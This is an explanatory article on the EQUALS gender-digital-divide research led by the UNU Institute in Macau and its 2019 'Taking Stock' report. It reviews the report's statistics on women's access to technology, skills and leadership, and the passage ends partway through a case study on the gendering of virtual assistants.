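# The EQUALS gender and digital inclusion research of the United Nations University Institute in Macau

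## How the Macau institute came to lead the EQUALS research, 2016–2018

The United Nations University Institute in Macau studies digital technology and its effects on developing societies. It belongs to the United Nations University (UNU), a network of research and training institutes with headquarters in Tokyo. From 2017 the institute led the research arm of EQUALS, an international partnership that works to close the gender digital divide, meaning the differences between women and men in access to digital technology, digital skills, and careers in the technology industry. The largest product of that work is *Taking Stock* (Sey and Hafkin, 2019), a report of more than 330 pages that the institute published in March 2019. It gathers the statistics and research then available on women and information and communication technology (ICT), a term that in the report covers computers, mobile phones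 and the internet.

### From software engineering to gender

The institute's first subject was software. Two studies between 1987 and 1989 had found a need for a UNU institute on computing in developing countries, and the University founded the International Institute for Software Technology in Macau on 12 March 1991. It opened in July 1992. According to Jesus (2023), staff under the first director, the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner, taught two-week courses at universities, first in China and later in Vietnam, India, the Philippines and elsewhere. They then chose two to four participants and brought them to Macau for a year or more to do research or build real systems. Four Chinese fellows spent over two years there writing software to dispatch trains. In the 2000s the institute added electronic government to its subjects, and in 2014 that programme became a separate UNU unit in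 Portugal. Jesus's list of the institute's projects, in a booklet for its thirtieth anniversary, has nothing on gender before 2017.

By 2015 the institute's only remaining employee was a finance officer, Michael Best recalled in UNU Institute in Macau's *End of an Era*, an interview on leaving in 2018. Best had come on leave from the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States to relaunch the institute as the UNU Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS). The relaunched institute planned three laboratories: one on peacebuilding, one on local data, and a Gender Tech Lab for technologies that promote women's empowerment. Best wanted about two-thirds of the effort to go into research and a third into policy. By 2018 the institute had a core group of researchers and a large outside network, but it was still small, which helps to explain why so many of the people who wrote the 2019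 report worked elsewhere.

The date when the institute took its present name is hard to establish. Its website uses "UNU Institute in Macau" on pages from 2018, such as *Temporary Relocation* (UNU Institute in Macau, 2018), a November notice about a move during building work. But someone has almost certainly put the new name into old pages since. The farewell interview uses "UNU Institute in Macau" for the body Best joined in 2015, and Huang (2018), in *2018 Recap and Season's Greetings*, counts 2018 as the third year since the institute's establishment. That count is right for UNU-CS but not for a body that opened in 1992.

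Official documents are better evidence. The 2019 report uses "UNU-CS", as do the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2019), which cover 2018 and came out in July 2019. The University Council's annual report of 31 March 2021 (United Nations, 2021) lists the institute as "UNU Institute in Macao". Official usage therefore changed between March 2019 and March 2021, and probably after July 2019. The legal name may not have changed. The institute's current description of itself (UNU Institute in Macau, *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development*) still gives International Institute for Software Technology as the full name, with the Macau name in brackets. United Nations University's *UNU@50 History* treats "UNU Macau" as a colloquial name for the same body.

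### The partnership and its research group

Five organisations founded EQUALS in 2016. Four were international public bodies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications; UN Women; the International Trade Centre, which helps small firms in poorer countries to export; and UNU itself. The fifth, GSMA, is the trade association of the world's mobile phone operators. The founders aimed to close the digital gender divide, which they believed was growing, by 2030. That is the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the fifth of which is gender equality. By March 2018 EQUALS had more than 50 partners, including companies, governments, universities and non-profits.

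EQUALS runs largely on its members' pledges. Partners had made more than 90 "commitments" by the September 2018 annual meeting, according to ITU's *EQUALS partners meet to reaffirm commitment to digital inclusion* (2018). One partner, The Code to Change, pledged a four-month mentoring programme for women and girls in the Netherlands and Pakistan. Three coalitions divide the work by subject, and each adopted goals for 2019 at the meeting. The EQUALS Research Group, which UNU leads through the institute, supplies all three with evidence.

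| Group | Led in 2018 by | Goal for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Access Coalition | GSMA | More women and girls use the internet in selected countries |
| Skills Coalition | GIZ (the German development agency) and UNESCO | Policymakers and practitioners use resources for teaching women and girls digital skills |
| Leadership Coalition | International Trade Centre and UN Women | Women who found technology firms have investors, mentors, training and tools |
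| Research Group | UNU | Organisations track and publish comparable data on women and men, and policymakers use reliable measures |

None of these goals contains a number, a baseline or a named country, so it would have been hard to tell at the end of 2019 whether a coalition had met its own. But many countries had no baseline to use, because sex-disaggregated data (statistics reported separately for women and men) were scarce outside Europe and North America. If a government publishes only the share of its whole population online, readers cannot tell whether women lag behind men. ITU's *The Need for An Evidence-Based Approach to Tackle the Gender Digital Divide* (2018), the outline of a workshop held that March with Best on the panel, gives this shortage as the reason for building EQUALS on evidence.

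The partnership argued for a research group because poor information can hide both problems and progress, leading governments and companies to act where they need not or fail to act where they should. This argument appears in EQUALS's *Global Experts Chart Course to use Knowledge to Bridge Digital Gender Divide*, the press release for the December 2017 meeting in Macau at which the group settled its programme.

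UNU's reason for giving the job to Macau has to be inferred, but the institute's fit with the subject is probably enough to explain it. The institute already had a laboratory for gender and technology, and a director who wanted research to reach policymakers. The University had also run a gender equality programme in Iceland since 2009, but that programme existed to train professionals.

Representatives of 22 academic institutions came to the December meeting, out of a group that then had 31 members. Their fields included gender and development studies, communications, computer science and business. They met to set a research agenda, draft a work plan for 2018, and fix the contents and timetable of a first report, which EQUALS expected in mid-2018.

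The group's report came out about nine months late. For the partnership's annual meeting, at the Yale Club in New York on 22 September 2018, the group had a summary of preliminary findings ready. UNU's rector, David Malone, attended with Araba Sey, the institute's principal research fellow, who led the group. UNU Institute in Macau's *Preliminary Findings of EQUALS Research Group Report* describes the summary as assessing equality in access, skills and leadership, setting out the barriers that women face, and reviewing the state of sex-disaggregated data. The detailed chapters and case studies were to follow in early 2019. Best's leave from Georgia Tech ended in the meantime, and by December Jingbo Huang, then assistant director, was writing the institute's review of the year, which listed the New York presentation as the first milestone.

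### Who wrote the 2019 report, and who paid

Sey edited the 2019 report with Nancy Hafkin, a specialist in gender, development and information technology who was an associate of the non-profit Women in Global Science and Technology. Fifty-three researchers from more than 20 members or associates of EQUALS contributed. Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development paid for the work. The ministry, GIZ and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, also provided operating funds for EQUALS as a whole.

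Some organisations had more than one role. GIZ co-led the Skills Coalition, and the report lists one of its advisers as a contributor, along with an official from the ministry. A manager at GSMA wrote the case study on GSMA's own programme for women customers, and a consultant at the International Trade Centre wrote the one on the Centre's scheme for women entrepreneurs. The success stories in these two case studies are therefore the organisations' own accounts rather than independent assessments.

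Much of the data on access comes from two of the founding partners, ITU and GSMA. ITU collates figures from national statistics offices, which it has encouraged since 2004 to report women and men separately. It did not regularly collect figures on mobile internet use, so for those Sey and Hafkin relied on GSMA, which surveys some countries and uses a statistical model to estimate the gender gap in others. GSMA is a trade association whose members profit when more women buy phones and data. This is not evidence that its estimates were distorted, but there was no comparable official series on mobile internet use to check them against.

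Sey and Hafkin state that the views in the report are the authors' own and not necessarily those of UNU or the other member organisations. The acknowledgements list all EQUALS partners among those who reviewed drafts or gave other support, so the partnership helped review or support a report about its own field of work.

### How the report works

Part One reviews existing material, most of it as of June 2018. The institute's project team wrote all of it except the case studies, using official statistics, academic research and "grey literature" (reports published outside academic journals). The first three chapters cover access, skills and leadership, matching the coalitions. The fourth covers what the editors call the dark side of the subject, such as online violence, harassment and unequal pay. The fifth collects barriers and recommendations from the literature, and the sixth covers how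 much sex-disaggregated data exists. Profiles of Argentina, Indonesia and Rwanda follow.

Part Two contains twelve chapters by members of the research group and invited authors, who wrote independently of one another and of the institute's review. Five chapters concern particular groups of people, including sexual minorities, women with disabilities and women farmers. Four concern skills, with subjects including the wage gap in 31 countries and call centres in South Africa. The last three address broader questions about technology and equality, and the final one is on artificial intelligence (AI). The editors' definition of ICT excludes AI except in that chapter, but Part One also covers it in case studies on women in AI research and on the female voices of digital assistants.

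The division matters to anyone citing the report, because a figure in Part One is usually another organisation's statistic, only as good as that organisation's data collection, while one in Part Two may be the chapter authors' own result.

A further source of confusion is arithmetic. There are two common ways to measure a gender gap, and both occur in the report:

- The absolute gap is the women's percentage minus the men's, in percentage points. A negative number means that women are behind.
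- The relative gap is the men's percentage minus the women's, divided by the men's percentage. It expresses how much less likely women are than men to have or do something.

Suppose that 40% of women and 50% of men in a country are online. The absolute gap is 40 − 50 = −10 percentage points, and the relative gap is (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%. The same difference sounds twice as bad when reported as a relative gap.

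The relative gap is the difference in percentage points divided by the men's percentage, so the same difference produces a larger relative gap where few men are online than where most are. As more people in a country come online, the difference in points may therefore grow while the relative gap shrinks.

Sey and Hafkin use the absolute gap unless they indicate otherwise, whereas ITU's best-known figure and GSMA's figures are relative. In the outline for the March 2018 workshop, ITU put the gap "between the proportion of males and females using the Internet" at 11.6% for 2017. By the formula that Sey and Hafkin attribute to ITU, women were 11.6% less likely than men to be online, though the wording suggests a difference of 11.6 percentage points. ITU's evidence in the outline that the divide "continues to grow" was a rise of about half a percentage point from 11% in 2013.

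The report's labels are sometimes confusing. A note under the chart of internet use by country describes the calculation as the men's figure minus the women's, but adds that a positive value means more women online, which would be true only if the men's figure were subtracted from the women's. The notes on GSMA's charts put the women's figure first, which reverses the sign of the usual relative gap. Anyone comparing two charts has to check which formula each uses and which figure is subtracted from the other.

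## What the 2019 report found in existing statistics

Part One of the 2019 report shows that women are behind men on most measures of access, skills and leadership. But the gaps vary so much that world averages describe few countries accurately, and a country that has closed the gap on one measure may still have a wide one on another.

### Access

ITU counted about 250 million fewer women than men online in 2017. Since 2013 the gap had grown in Africa and shrunk in the other regions. The Americas were the only region where women outnumbered men online.

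Sey and Hafkin conclude that a country's wealth does not predict its digital gender gap. Women's internet use ranged from 6 percentage points above men's to 16 points below, and Germany and Austria were among the ten countries where women were furthest behind. Japan and South Korea were in the bottom ten for computer use. The conclusion may be right, but the mix of countries with data favours it. Of the 78 economies that reported computer use by sex, 34 were in Europe and only six in Africa. Rich countries may be in the bottom ten partly because so many poor ones supplied no figures.

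The gender gap was wider for mobile internet use. GSMA estimated that women in low- and middle-income countries were 26% less likely than men to use it, with regional gaps ranging from 4% in Latin America and East Asia to 70% in South Asia. About 1.2 billion women in these countries did not use it.

By 2025 that gap was less than half as wide. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) puts it at 12%, or 200 million fewer women than men. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* gives the underlying shares as 74% of men and 65% of women, an absolute gap of 9 points. The gap had narrowed substantially between 2017 and 2020, according to Devex's opinion article *Urgent action is needed to close the mobile gender gap*, but GSMA's *Progress closing the mobile internet gender gap stalls in LMICs* (2025) reported no real movement in 2024, when the gap was 14%.

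The Devex article gives the 2017 gap as 25%, while the 2019 report gives 26%, probably because GSMA later recalculated the figure. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) still combines interviews with modelling and draws on more than 16,000 face-to-face surveys in 14 countries.

Using a phone is also different from owning one. A woman who borrows her husband's phone counts as a user, but he decides when she has it and can see what she did with it. In all 34 economies that reported phone use by sex, more than half the population used one, and the lowest figure for women was 68.5%, in Zimbabwe. ITU had only just begun to collect figures on ownership. Of the 40 economies that supplied them, all but Burundi (7.3%) reported that more than half of women owned a phone. GSMA counts people as owners only if they have their own SIM card (or a phone that needs none) and use it at least monthly.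 It put the gender gap in ownership at 10% in 2018, and now puts it at 7%, with a gap of 13% for smartphones.

What women can do once they are online is harder to measure. Sey and Hafkin use the term "meaningful access" for uses of technology that can change a person's opportunities, but they found comparable statistics for only one such use, digital finance. The statistics come from the World Bank's Global Findex, which surveys representative samples of adults every three years. In 2017, men were more likely than women to make or receive digital payments in every region except Oceania, which here meant Australia and New Zealand. Women were slightly ahead in Lesotho, Argentina and Mongolia.

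A small gender gap is not always a good sign, because it can occur where few people of either sex use a service. In the Philippines and Laos, more women than men shopped or paid bills online, but few people did so overall.

Sey and Hafkin also argue that the gap widens as the technology becomes more sophisticated and expensive. GSMA's figures from 2018 fit this: women were 10% less likely than men to own a phone, 26% less likely to use mobile internet and 33% less likely to use mobile money, though the last figure covers a different set of countries.

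### Skills

Across 49 countries, an average of 3.5% of women and 7.8% of men could write a computer program. Men were also ahead in simpler tasks, such as moving a file or using a formula in a spreadsheet. In 35 of 53 countries, women did not lead in any of the eight basic skills that ITU's data cover.

ITU's figures come from surveys in which respondents describe their own abilities, and several studies have found that men tend to overestimate their digital skills while women underestimate theirs. If so, the true gap is smaller than the reported one. The 2019 report also describes the same programming data in two ways, as the share of people who can write a program and as the share who used programming skills in the last year. A woman who learned to program at university but has no reason to do it at work would count only under the first description.

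Tests do find a modest gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults on practical computer tasks, such as finding a job agency through a search engine, judging the information and registering. Slightly more men than women reached the higher levels. At the highest level the difference was 5.1 points in Japan, 3.7 in Britain and 2.7 in Germany. The tasks do not involve programming, so the results cannot be used to correct ITU's figure, but they suggest that men's overconfidence is not the whole explanation.

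Sey and Hafkin add that the programming gap is wider in advanced economies. In percentage points this looks clear. Men led by 12.7 points in Luxembourg, 11.9 in Iceland and 10.4 in Denmark, but by only 0.4 in Egypt and 0.3 in Zimbabwe. Far more people program in Iceland and Denmark, however, and that leaves room for a larger difference in points. The relative gap, which divides the difference by the men's percentage, gives another picture:

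| | Women who program | Men who program | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 49 countries | 3.5% | 7.8% | −4.3 points | 55% |
| Denmark | 9% | about 19% | −10.4 points | about 54% |
| Iceland | 12% | about 24% | −11.9 points | about 50% |
| Brunei | 17% | about 17% | 0 | 0 |

The relative gaps and the men's percentages for the three countries are calculated here from the 2019 report's rounded figures, so the results for Denmark and Iceland could be off by a point or two. Even so, in relative terms, Danish women were about as far behind Danish men as women were behind men on average, and Icelandic women were slightly less far behind. Women in both countries were also much more likely to program than women elsewhere.

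Two Nordic countries are too few to show that the gap is wider in rich countries generally. The small gaps in poor countries are also weak evidence, because a gap measured in percentage points is small wherever few people can program. If 0.6% of men and 0.3% of women could program, the absolute gap would be only 0.3 points, but the relative gap would be 50%. The claim that the gap is wider in rich countries therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. Brunei and Qatar are better examples of equality, since women had caught up with men in Brunei and were a point ahead in Qatar. The report lists both among "less advanced or developing countries", but both are rich. GSMA's 26% gap for mobile internet is relative, so it is not directly comparable with the programming gap in points.

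The gap in advanced skills probably has more to do with what girls choose to study than with how well they do at school. In the OECD's 2015 tests of 15-year-olds, girls were only 8 points behind boys in mathematics and 4 in science, and they were 27 ahead in reading. But 4.8% of boys expected to become ICT professionals, compared with 0.4% of girls. At university, women made up about 55% of those in the natural sciences, 29% in computing and 27% in engineering.

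One of the report's key findings wrongly gives 35% as the proportion of women who major in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). According to the chapter, roughly 35% of STEM graduates are women.

Other routes into programming had not closed the gap. Women made up nearly 40% of students at coding bootcamps, which are short, intensive courses. In free online courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, men outnumbered women five to one in computer science, although several studies found that women who enrolled in such courses were as likely as men to finish. By May 2018, EQUALS had counted 857 projects for women and girls in technology, 143 of which taught coding. Sey and Hafkin found no good research on whether the new kinds of training narrow the gap.

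### Leadership

Women have held slightly more than 40% of the world's high-skill jobs since 2000, but few of these jobs are in technology. On average, women make up less than 35% of people in ICT and related professions, but the share varies widely by country. According to the International Labour Organization (ILO), women were 45% of ICT professionals in Peru and 14% in Mexico. Among electrical and electronic trades workers, they were 60% in Peru and 2% in Mexico. The 60% figure may result from a small sample or an unusual classification of jobs, since the share in Europe is only 3% to 5%.

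Women are even scarcer in senior positions, but few statistics at that level cover the industry specifically, so Sey and Hafkin had to rely on private surveys and academic studies. Their figures often differ, partly because definitions of the industry vary. In Europe, for instance, women held 27% of board seats at telecommunications companies, the highest share of any sector, while a study of several countries found that they held around 15% at such companies.

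By the institute's own count, in June 2018 women ran the ICT ministry in 28 of 203 countries and territories, and the telecommunications regulator in 25.

Women also received less funding for new companies. In a study of 6,793 American firms that received venture capital between 2011 and 2013, 2.7% had a woman as chief executive, and those firms got 3% of the money. Because the two percentages are close, the gap was mainly due to how few of the funded firms were led by women. The study could not show how many women had applied and been refused.

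### Harms

The chapter on the "dark side" of technology includes among its opening findings that about 73% of women have encountered or experienced some form of online violence. It gives no source for this figure, and it also states that global data are hard to find and that there is no international repository. The figure is therefore too poorly supported to use.

National and regional surveys produce much lower numbers, though they measure different things. One in ten women in the European Union had experienced online violence since the age of 15. In Pakistan, 40% of women had faced online harassment. In the United States, 21% of women aged 18 to 29 had been sexually harassed online, compared with 9% of men that age. Across all ages, however, American men were more likely than women to report online harassment in general (44% compared with 37%). Underreporting probably makes these figures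 too low.

With so little data, Sey and Hafkin use two substitutes. The first is offline violence. The World Health Organization estimates that one in three women will experience violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. This is a weak proxy, because a country can have much violence at home and few women online. The second is legislation. By May 2018, 140 of 194 countries had laws on cybercrime. Of 189 countries, 59 had no law against sexual harassment at work, 123 had none for schools and 157 had none for public spaces. These counts don't show whether anyone enforces the laws. In Pakistan, a woman who reports online harassment has to disclose her phone number and identity card, which may expose her to more harassment.

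Statistics on unequal pay are better, but not for the technology industry. The ILO had data on pay gaps by occupation for only 23 economies, none in Africa or Oceania, and used broad categories such as managers and technicians. In the ten European economies, men in these categories earned between 6.6% and 38% more than women.

Studies disagree on whether the gender pay gap is smaller in technology than in other work. The United States Department of Commerce found a smaller gap in STEM jobs than in others. Glassdoor, a website where employees report their salaries, compared people of similar age, education, experience and job title and found a larger gap in technology (28.3%) than among all workers (5.9%). The 2019 report applies the 28.3% figure to technology workers as a whole, but the article it cites for that figure is about programmers.

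### Barriers and remedies

Sey and Hafkin sort the obstacles in the literature into six kinds, most of which affect access, skills and leadership alike.

| Barrier | How it holds women back | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Rural areas lack signal, and the gap in phone ownership is wider there than in towns | Extend networks and offer services that suit women's lives |
| Money | One gigabyte of data in Africa cost about 18% of monthly income, and many women do not control their own money | Cut the price to 2% of average monthly income |
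| Ability and aptitude | Some women lack basic literacy, and girls underrate their own skills | Teach digital skills and train teachers to encourage girls |
| Interest and perceived relevance | Little content exists in local languages, and girls see few women in technology careers | Produce useful local content; provide role models and mentors |
| Safety and security | Abuse drives women off platforms, and the prospect of harassment deters them from courses and jobs | Combine public education, technical safeguards and enforceable laws |
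| Social and institutional setting | Norms keep some women out of internet cafés, and employers expect unlimited hours | Challenge stereotypes, change hiring and promotion, and offer flexible work and childcare |

The barriers overlap, so removing one may achieve little. Networks are usually good in cities, but poor women there were still nearly 50% less likely than poor men to use the internet, according to the World Wide Web Foundation. The literature also contains stronger proposals for companies than those in the table, including compulsory quotas, published figures on hiring and promotion, and pressure from shareholders.

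Few of these proposals are backed by evidence that they work. GSMA's programme is typical. By December 2018, 37 mobile operators had made 52 commitments to reduce the gap among their customers, and GSMA credited them with reaching more than 12 million additional women. But phone use was rising anyway, and the case study does not compare these operators with any that made no commitment.

Sey and Hafkin admit that no single strategy works and that the research sometimes conflicts, as it does on childcare and family leave. One group of scholars argues that having children is the main thing that keeps women out of science and engineering, in which case better childcare should help a great deal. Another group finds that women leave technology jobs mainly because employers block their progress, which better childcare would not change. One American study found that marriage and children affected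 men's and women's chances of entering computer science equally.

Earlier studies advised women entrepreneurs to learn the language of finance, build wider networks and pitch more like men. Later researchers found that many women had done all this and still fell short, and investors' habits may explain why. Venture capital firms with women on their teams were twice as likely to fund businesses with female partners.

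### Missing data

Of roughly 195 countries, 34 had reported data by sex to ITU on mobile phone use, 40 on phone ownership and 78 on computer use. Even on these questions, the simplest in the field, coverage ranged from about 17% to 40% of countries. Data on programming covered 49 countries, about a quarter. There was no global data series on online violence or women's ownership of technology firms.

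Data on trends are worse than data for single years, because few countries report every year. For instance, UNESCO's figures on women in engineering research covered nine African countries in 2010 and three others in 2015. An African average would have changed even if nothing had changed in any of the twelve countries.

Countries and agencies also use different definitions. UNESCO treats ICT as a separate field of study, while the OECD does not, so the two cannot produce the same count of women studying it. There is no international agreement on how to measure digital skills above the basic level, and technology keeps changing what a basic skill is. Many statistics offices and universities have little capacity for research. Private companies know a good deal about what women do online but rarely publish it. Most surveys record only whether a person is male or female, which hides differences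 by income, age, disability or sexuality.

The shortage is avoidable. The World Bank's survey of financial services covered 144 countries, far more than ITU could, because the Bank surveys people directly instead of relying on each government to do so. Contributors to the 2019 report tried similar approaches, using the After Access household surveys in Africa, Asia and Latin America and estimates from Facebook data.

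## The original studies in the 2019 report, including those on AI

Official statistics can show how many fewer women than men are online, but rarely why. A woman may have no phone because she is poor or left school early, which would keep a man offline too, or because of something specific to being a woman. Distinguishing these causes requires data on the sex, income, schooling and phone use of the same individuals.

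### Household surveys and the causes of the gap

Gillwald, Galpaya and Aguero's chapter of the 2019 report, *Towards understanding the digital gender gap in the global South*, uses data broken down by sex for 17 countries. The data come from After Access, a set of household surveys carried out mostly in 2017 by the research organisations Research ICT Africa, LIRNEasia (in Asia) and DIRSI (in Latin America). Phone companies' records would have been a poor substitute, because most customers in these countries use prepaid SIM cards, which do not reveal the owner's sex, and many people have several.

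The researchers drew a random sample of urban and rural census districts, then of households within them, and interviewed one randomly chosen person aged 15 or over in each household. They chose sample sizes to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points for each country as a whole. The margin is wider for smaller groups, such as rural women.

| Country | Gender gap in phone ownership | Gender gap in internet use |
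|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 57% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 46% |
| Ghana | 16% | 34% |
| Kenya | 10% | 31% |
| South Africa | Women ahead | 12% |

These must be relative gaps. Internet use in India was about as low as in the poorest African countries surveyed, where it ranged from roughly 5% to 20%, so a gap of 57 percentage points would be impossible.

Richer countries in the surveys generally had smaller gender gaps, a pattern that Sey and Hafkin did not find in the official data, which overrepresents Europe. India was an exception, as its income per head was similar to Kenya's but its gap in phone ownership was more than four times as wide.

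For the seven African countries, Gillwald and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They conclude that education and income are the main determinants of who is online. But women were still less likely than comparable men to use the internet, and less likely to own a phone in every country except South Africa, where they were more likely to own one. The chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers cannot work out how much of the African gap education and income explain. Location also mattered, since women in towns had better access than men in the countryside.

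#### Myanmar

In Myanmar, completing secondary school was associated with 55% higher odds of owning a phone, and having a job with 84% higher odds. The model also controlled for age, household spending, electricity, television and the share of a person's friends who had phones. Gillwald and colleagues write that being a woman still reduced the "chance" of owning a phone by 42% after accounting for all these factors.

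The 42% almost certainly refers to odds, like the model's other results. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A man with a 70% chance of owning a phone has odds of 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Cutting these by 42% gives a woman odds of 1.35, or a chance of about 57.5%. If the 42% applied to the chance itself, hers would be 40.6%.

The raw figures fit the first reading. The model probably uses a survey that LIRNEasia carried out in Myanmar between February and May 2015 (GSMA, 2016), since the lead author of the paper describing the model was on the survey team. GSMA's *Mobile phones, internet and gender in Myanmar* reports that the survey covered more than 12,000 people, 40% of whom owned a phone. Women were 29% less likely than men to own one, with rates of 33% for women and 47% for men. Reducing the men's odds by 42% gives a rate of 34%, one percentage point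 above the women's actual rate.

Education, jobs and household wealth explain very little of the gap in Myanmar, if the model does use these data. The comparison is rough, because adding controls to a logistic model can change the odds even when the controls are unrelated to sex. Controlling for friends' phone ownership may also hide part of the effect of being a woman. If women's friends are mostly women, fewer of those friends will own phones, and the model will attribute some of the gap to friends.

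The result surprised the researchers because women in Myanmar have relatively high status and usually manage the family's money. Interviews and observation suggested that a woman would decide when the family could afford a phone, but whoever worked or studied outside the home then took it with them, so she might be without a phone for most of the day.

#### Latin America

In Latin America, the researchers measured how much people did with technology. Their index averages eight indicators, including smartphone ownership, the range of apps a person uses, and years of experience online. Women scored about 18% below men in Peru and Guatemala, and about 5% below in Argentina, Colombia and Paraguay.

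They then split each gap in two, adapting a method that the economist Hugo Ñopo used for wages. The method estimates how far women would trail men if both had the same ages, schooling, occupations, income levels and so on. The part that would disappear is "explained", and the rest is "unexplained". Across the five countries the gap averaged about 10%, and differences in occupation accounted for 2.5 points of it. Children in the household added 0.4 points. They seem to help adults learn to use technology, but they also take up women's time.

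The unexplained part of the gap was not statistically significant in Argentina, Colombia and Paraguay. In Peru and Guatemala it was more than half of the gap. This unexplained difference was at least 9%, nearly twice the whole gap in the other three countries.

Gillwald and colleagues infer that Peru and Guatemala should tackle stereotypes and sexism, while the other three countries should concentrate on women's education and jobs. The first inference is weaker than it looks, because sexism is only one possible cause of the unexplained part of the gap, which includes the effects of everything the survey did not measure. Sexism also contributes to the explained part. LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess chapter in UNU-Equals report on gender digital equality* (2019) points out that social norms affect women's phone ownership both directly and through their literacy and income. If employers refused to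 hire women, for example, the resulting differences in employment and income could fully "explain" the gap.

#### Hilbert's objection

Eight years earlier, Hilbert (2011) had reached a more optimistic conclusion from a larger comparison. *Digital Gender Divide or Technologically Empowered Women in Developing Countries?* analysed data from 12 Latin American and 13 African countries for 2005 to 2008. Fewer women than men used digital technology, but after controlling for employment, education and income, women used it more than men. A summary on Hilbert's website, *ICT might be the most tangible tool we have right now*, presents this as refuting the idea that women use technology less because their tastes differ.

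If Hilbert is right, schooling and jobs for women should be enough to close the gap. Phone ownership in South Africa fits that view, and the results for Argentina, Colombia and Paraguay are at least compatible with it. The results for Myanmar, Peru, Guatemala and the other six African countries are incompatible with it. GSMA Intelligence's *Are women less likely to use mobile?* (2020), an analysis of surveys from 2017 to 2019, also provides evidence against it, since women remained less likely to own a phone, own a smartphone or use mobile internet after controls for social and economic differences.

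The age of Hilbert's data may explain some of the disagreement. Internet use in Rwanda, Tanzania and Mozambique was below 3% in 2008, so the few women online there were probably unusual in ways that his controls did not capture. His data also left out Asia, where After Access found its widest gaps in phone ownership. Hilbert's main point, that poverty and lack of schooling keep many women offline, has held up well, but the reversal has not held up as a general rule. Ali Acilar and Øystein Sæbø's review of research from 2010 to 2020, described in *Women in developing countries lag behind in digitalisation* (2022), also points to social and cultural conditions.

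### Caution online

Women who get online may use the internet differently because they expect abuse. In 2017 the LIRNEasia researchers interviewed 98 people in Myanmar who had been online for at least a year. Both men and women complained that strangers hacked their Facebook accounts. Women also feared that someone would edit their photographs into pornography and use it for extortion, and for this reason many posted no pictures of themselves or showed only their faces. Some opened accounts under men's names, and others shared a male relative's account and only read the news feed.

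A study of teenagers in São Paulo, also in Sey and Hafkin, had similar findings. Researchers from Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre for internet statistics, and their partners held 16 single-sex discussion groups in September 2016, each with five internet users aged 11 to 17. Both boys and girls thought parents watched girls' internet use more closely. Every group knew of cases in which someone had shared a nude photograph, usually of a girl, without consent, and participants commonly blamed the girl for taking it.

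Neither study can show how common these experiences are. The São Paulo groups had 80 participants from one metropolitan area, and both studies left out people who had stayed offline altogether, perhaps for the same reasons.

### Estimates from Facebook

Household surveys are expensive, and official figures on internet use by sex existed for only 46% of countries. Ridhi Kashyap of the University of Oxford and Ingmar Weber of the Qatar Computing Research Institute describe a cheaper method in a case study in Sey and Hafkin. Facebook tells advertisers how many users they could reach in a given country, by age and sex, and anyone with an account can look up these numbers for free.

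With their colleague Masoomali Fatehkia, they divided the number of women on Facebook in each country by the number of men, so a value of 1 means equal numbers. In countries with official figures, this ratio correlated closely with ITU's data on internet use and GSMA's on mobile phones. They used these countries to build a statistical model that estimates the gender gap in internet use from the Facebook ratio, then applied it to countries with no official figure. The model predicted known internet gaps better than one that relied on national income, literacy gaps and similar statistics. It added the most coverage among poorer countries. The team also built a website to publish regular updates.

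The method is least certain in countries without official figures, where it is most useful. The researchers could test it only in countries that had such figures, and those are disproportionately rich. If the link between Facebook use and internet use is different in the other countries, the estimates there will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell. The interviews in Myanmar give a reason to worry, because Facebook counts a woman who poses as a man as male and doesn't count a woman who borrows her husband's account. Both would make the gap look wider than it is. The estimates also depend on a private company continuing to supply the data.

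### Counting women in AI and software

The institute collected its own data on women in AI. In another case study in Sey and Hafkin, Michael Best and Dhaval Modi began with a 2018 list of 100 promising AI start-ups compiled by the research firm CB Insights. They were able to determine the sex of the top executives at 95 of them. Women held 18% of these posts. Two companies had equal numbers of women and men, none had a majority of women, and one in five had no women in top executive posts.

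They also looked at the 20 American universities that *US News & World Report* ranked highest for graduate study in AI. Using staff pages and lists of laboratory members, they found figures for 18. The average share of women among AI faculty was 22%, ranging from 8% at the University of Pennsylvania to 43% at Harvard.

These counts are small and simple, and much of their value is that anyone could repeat them. However, they describe elites. The start-ups are companies that one firm thought promising, and the list excludes giants such as Google, which employ far more people. The university figure seems to be an average of percentages, so a department with five AI specialists would count as much as one with fifty. A count at a single date also cannot show whether women do not apply, do not get hired or do not stay. The case study's only figure for the field as a whole is an estimate by the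 Microsoft researcher Hannah Wallach that women made up 13.5% of people in machine learning. The three figures cover different groups, so they do not show that women do better at the top.

Michael Madaio and Sey studied programmers, using survey data that three online communities had released in 2017. Women made up 4% of about 100,000 respondents from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and 2% of 5,500 from GitHub, where they share code. They made up 16% of 25,000 respondents from HackerRank, which runs coding contests. Madaio and Sey cite an estimate that women hold nearly 20% of software development jobs.

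The low figures for Stack Overflow and GitHub may understate women's presence. The surveys were voluntary, and women on Stack Overflow were more likely than men to read without posting or registering, so they may also have been less likely to take part in a survey. The case study does not state whether its totals include people who skipped the question on gender. Including them would lower women's share.

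Among GitHub's respondents, women and men were about equally interested in contributing to open-source projects, but women thought it significantly less likely that they would do so. Lack of interest therefore does not seem to be the problem, at least among women already on the site. The difference matters for careers because recruiters look at GitHub contributions when hiring.

### The voices of virtual assistants

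Sey and Lisandra Fesalbon asked whether AI products reflect stereotypes about women's work. They searched app stores and published lists and found 129 products, most of them free. Ninety-eight were virtual assistants, which answer requests and handle tasks such as email and calendars, and 31 were text-to-speech programs, which read text aloud. They looked up the products' names in a dictionary of male and female names. They also listened to demonstrations of the voices and classed higher-pitched ones as female and deeper ones as male.

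| | Female | Neutral, or a choice of both |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants' names | 41% | 28% |
| Assistants' voices | 68% | 13% |
| Assistants' appearance | 50% | 29% |

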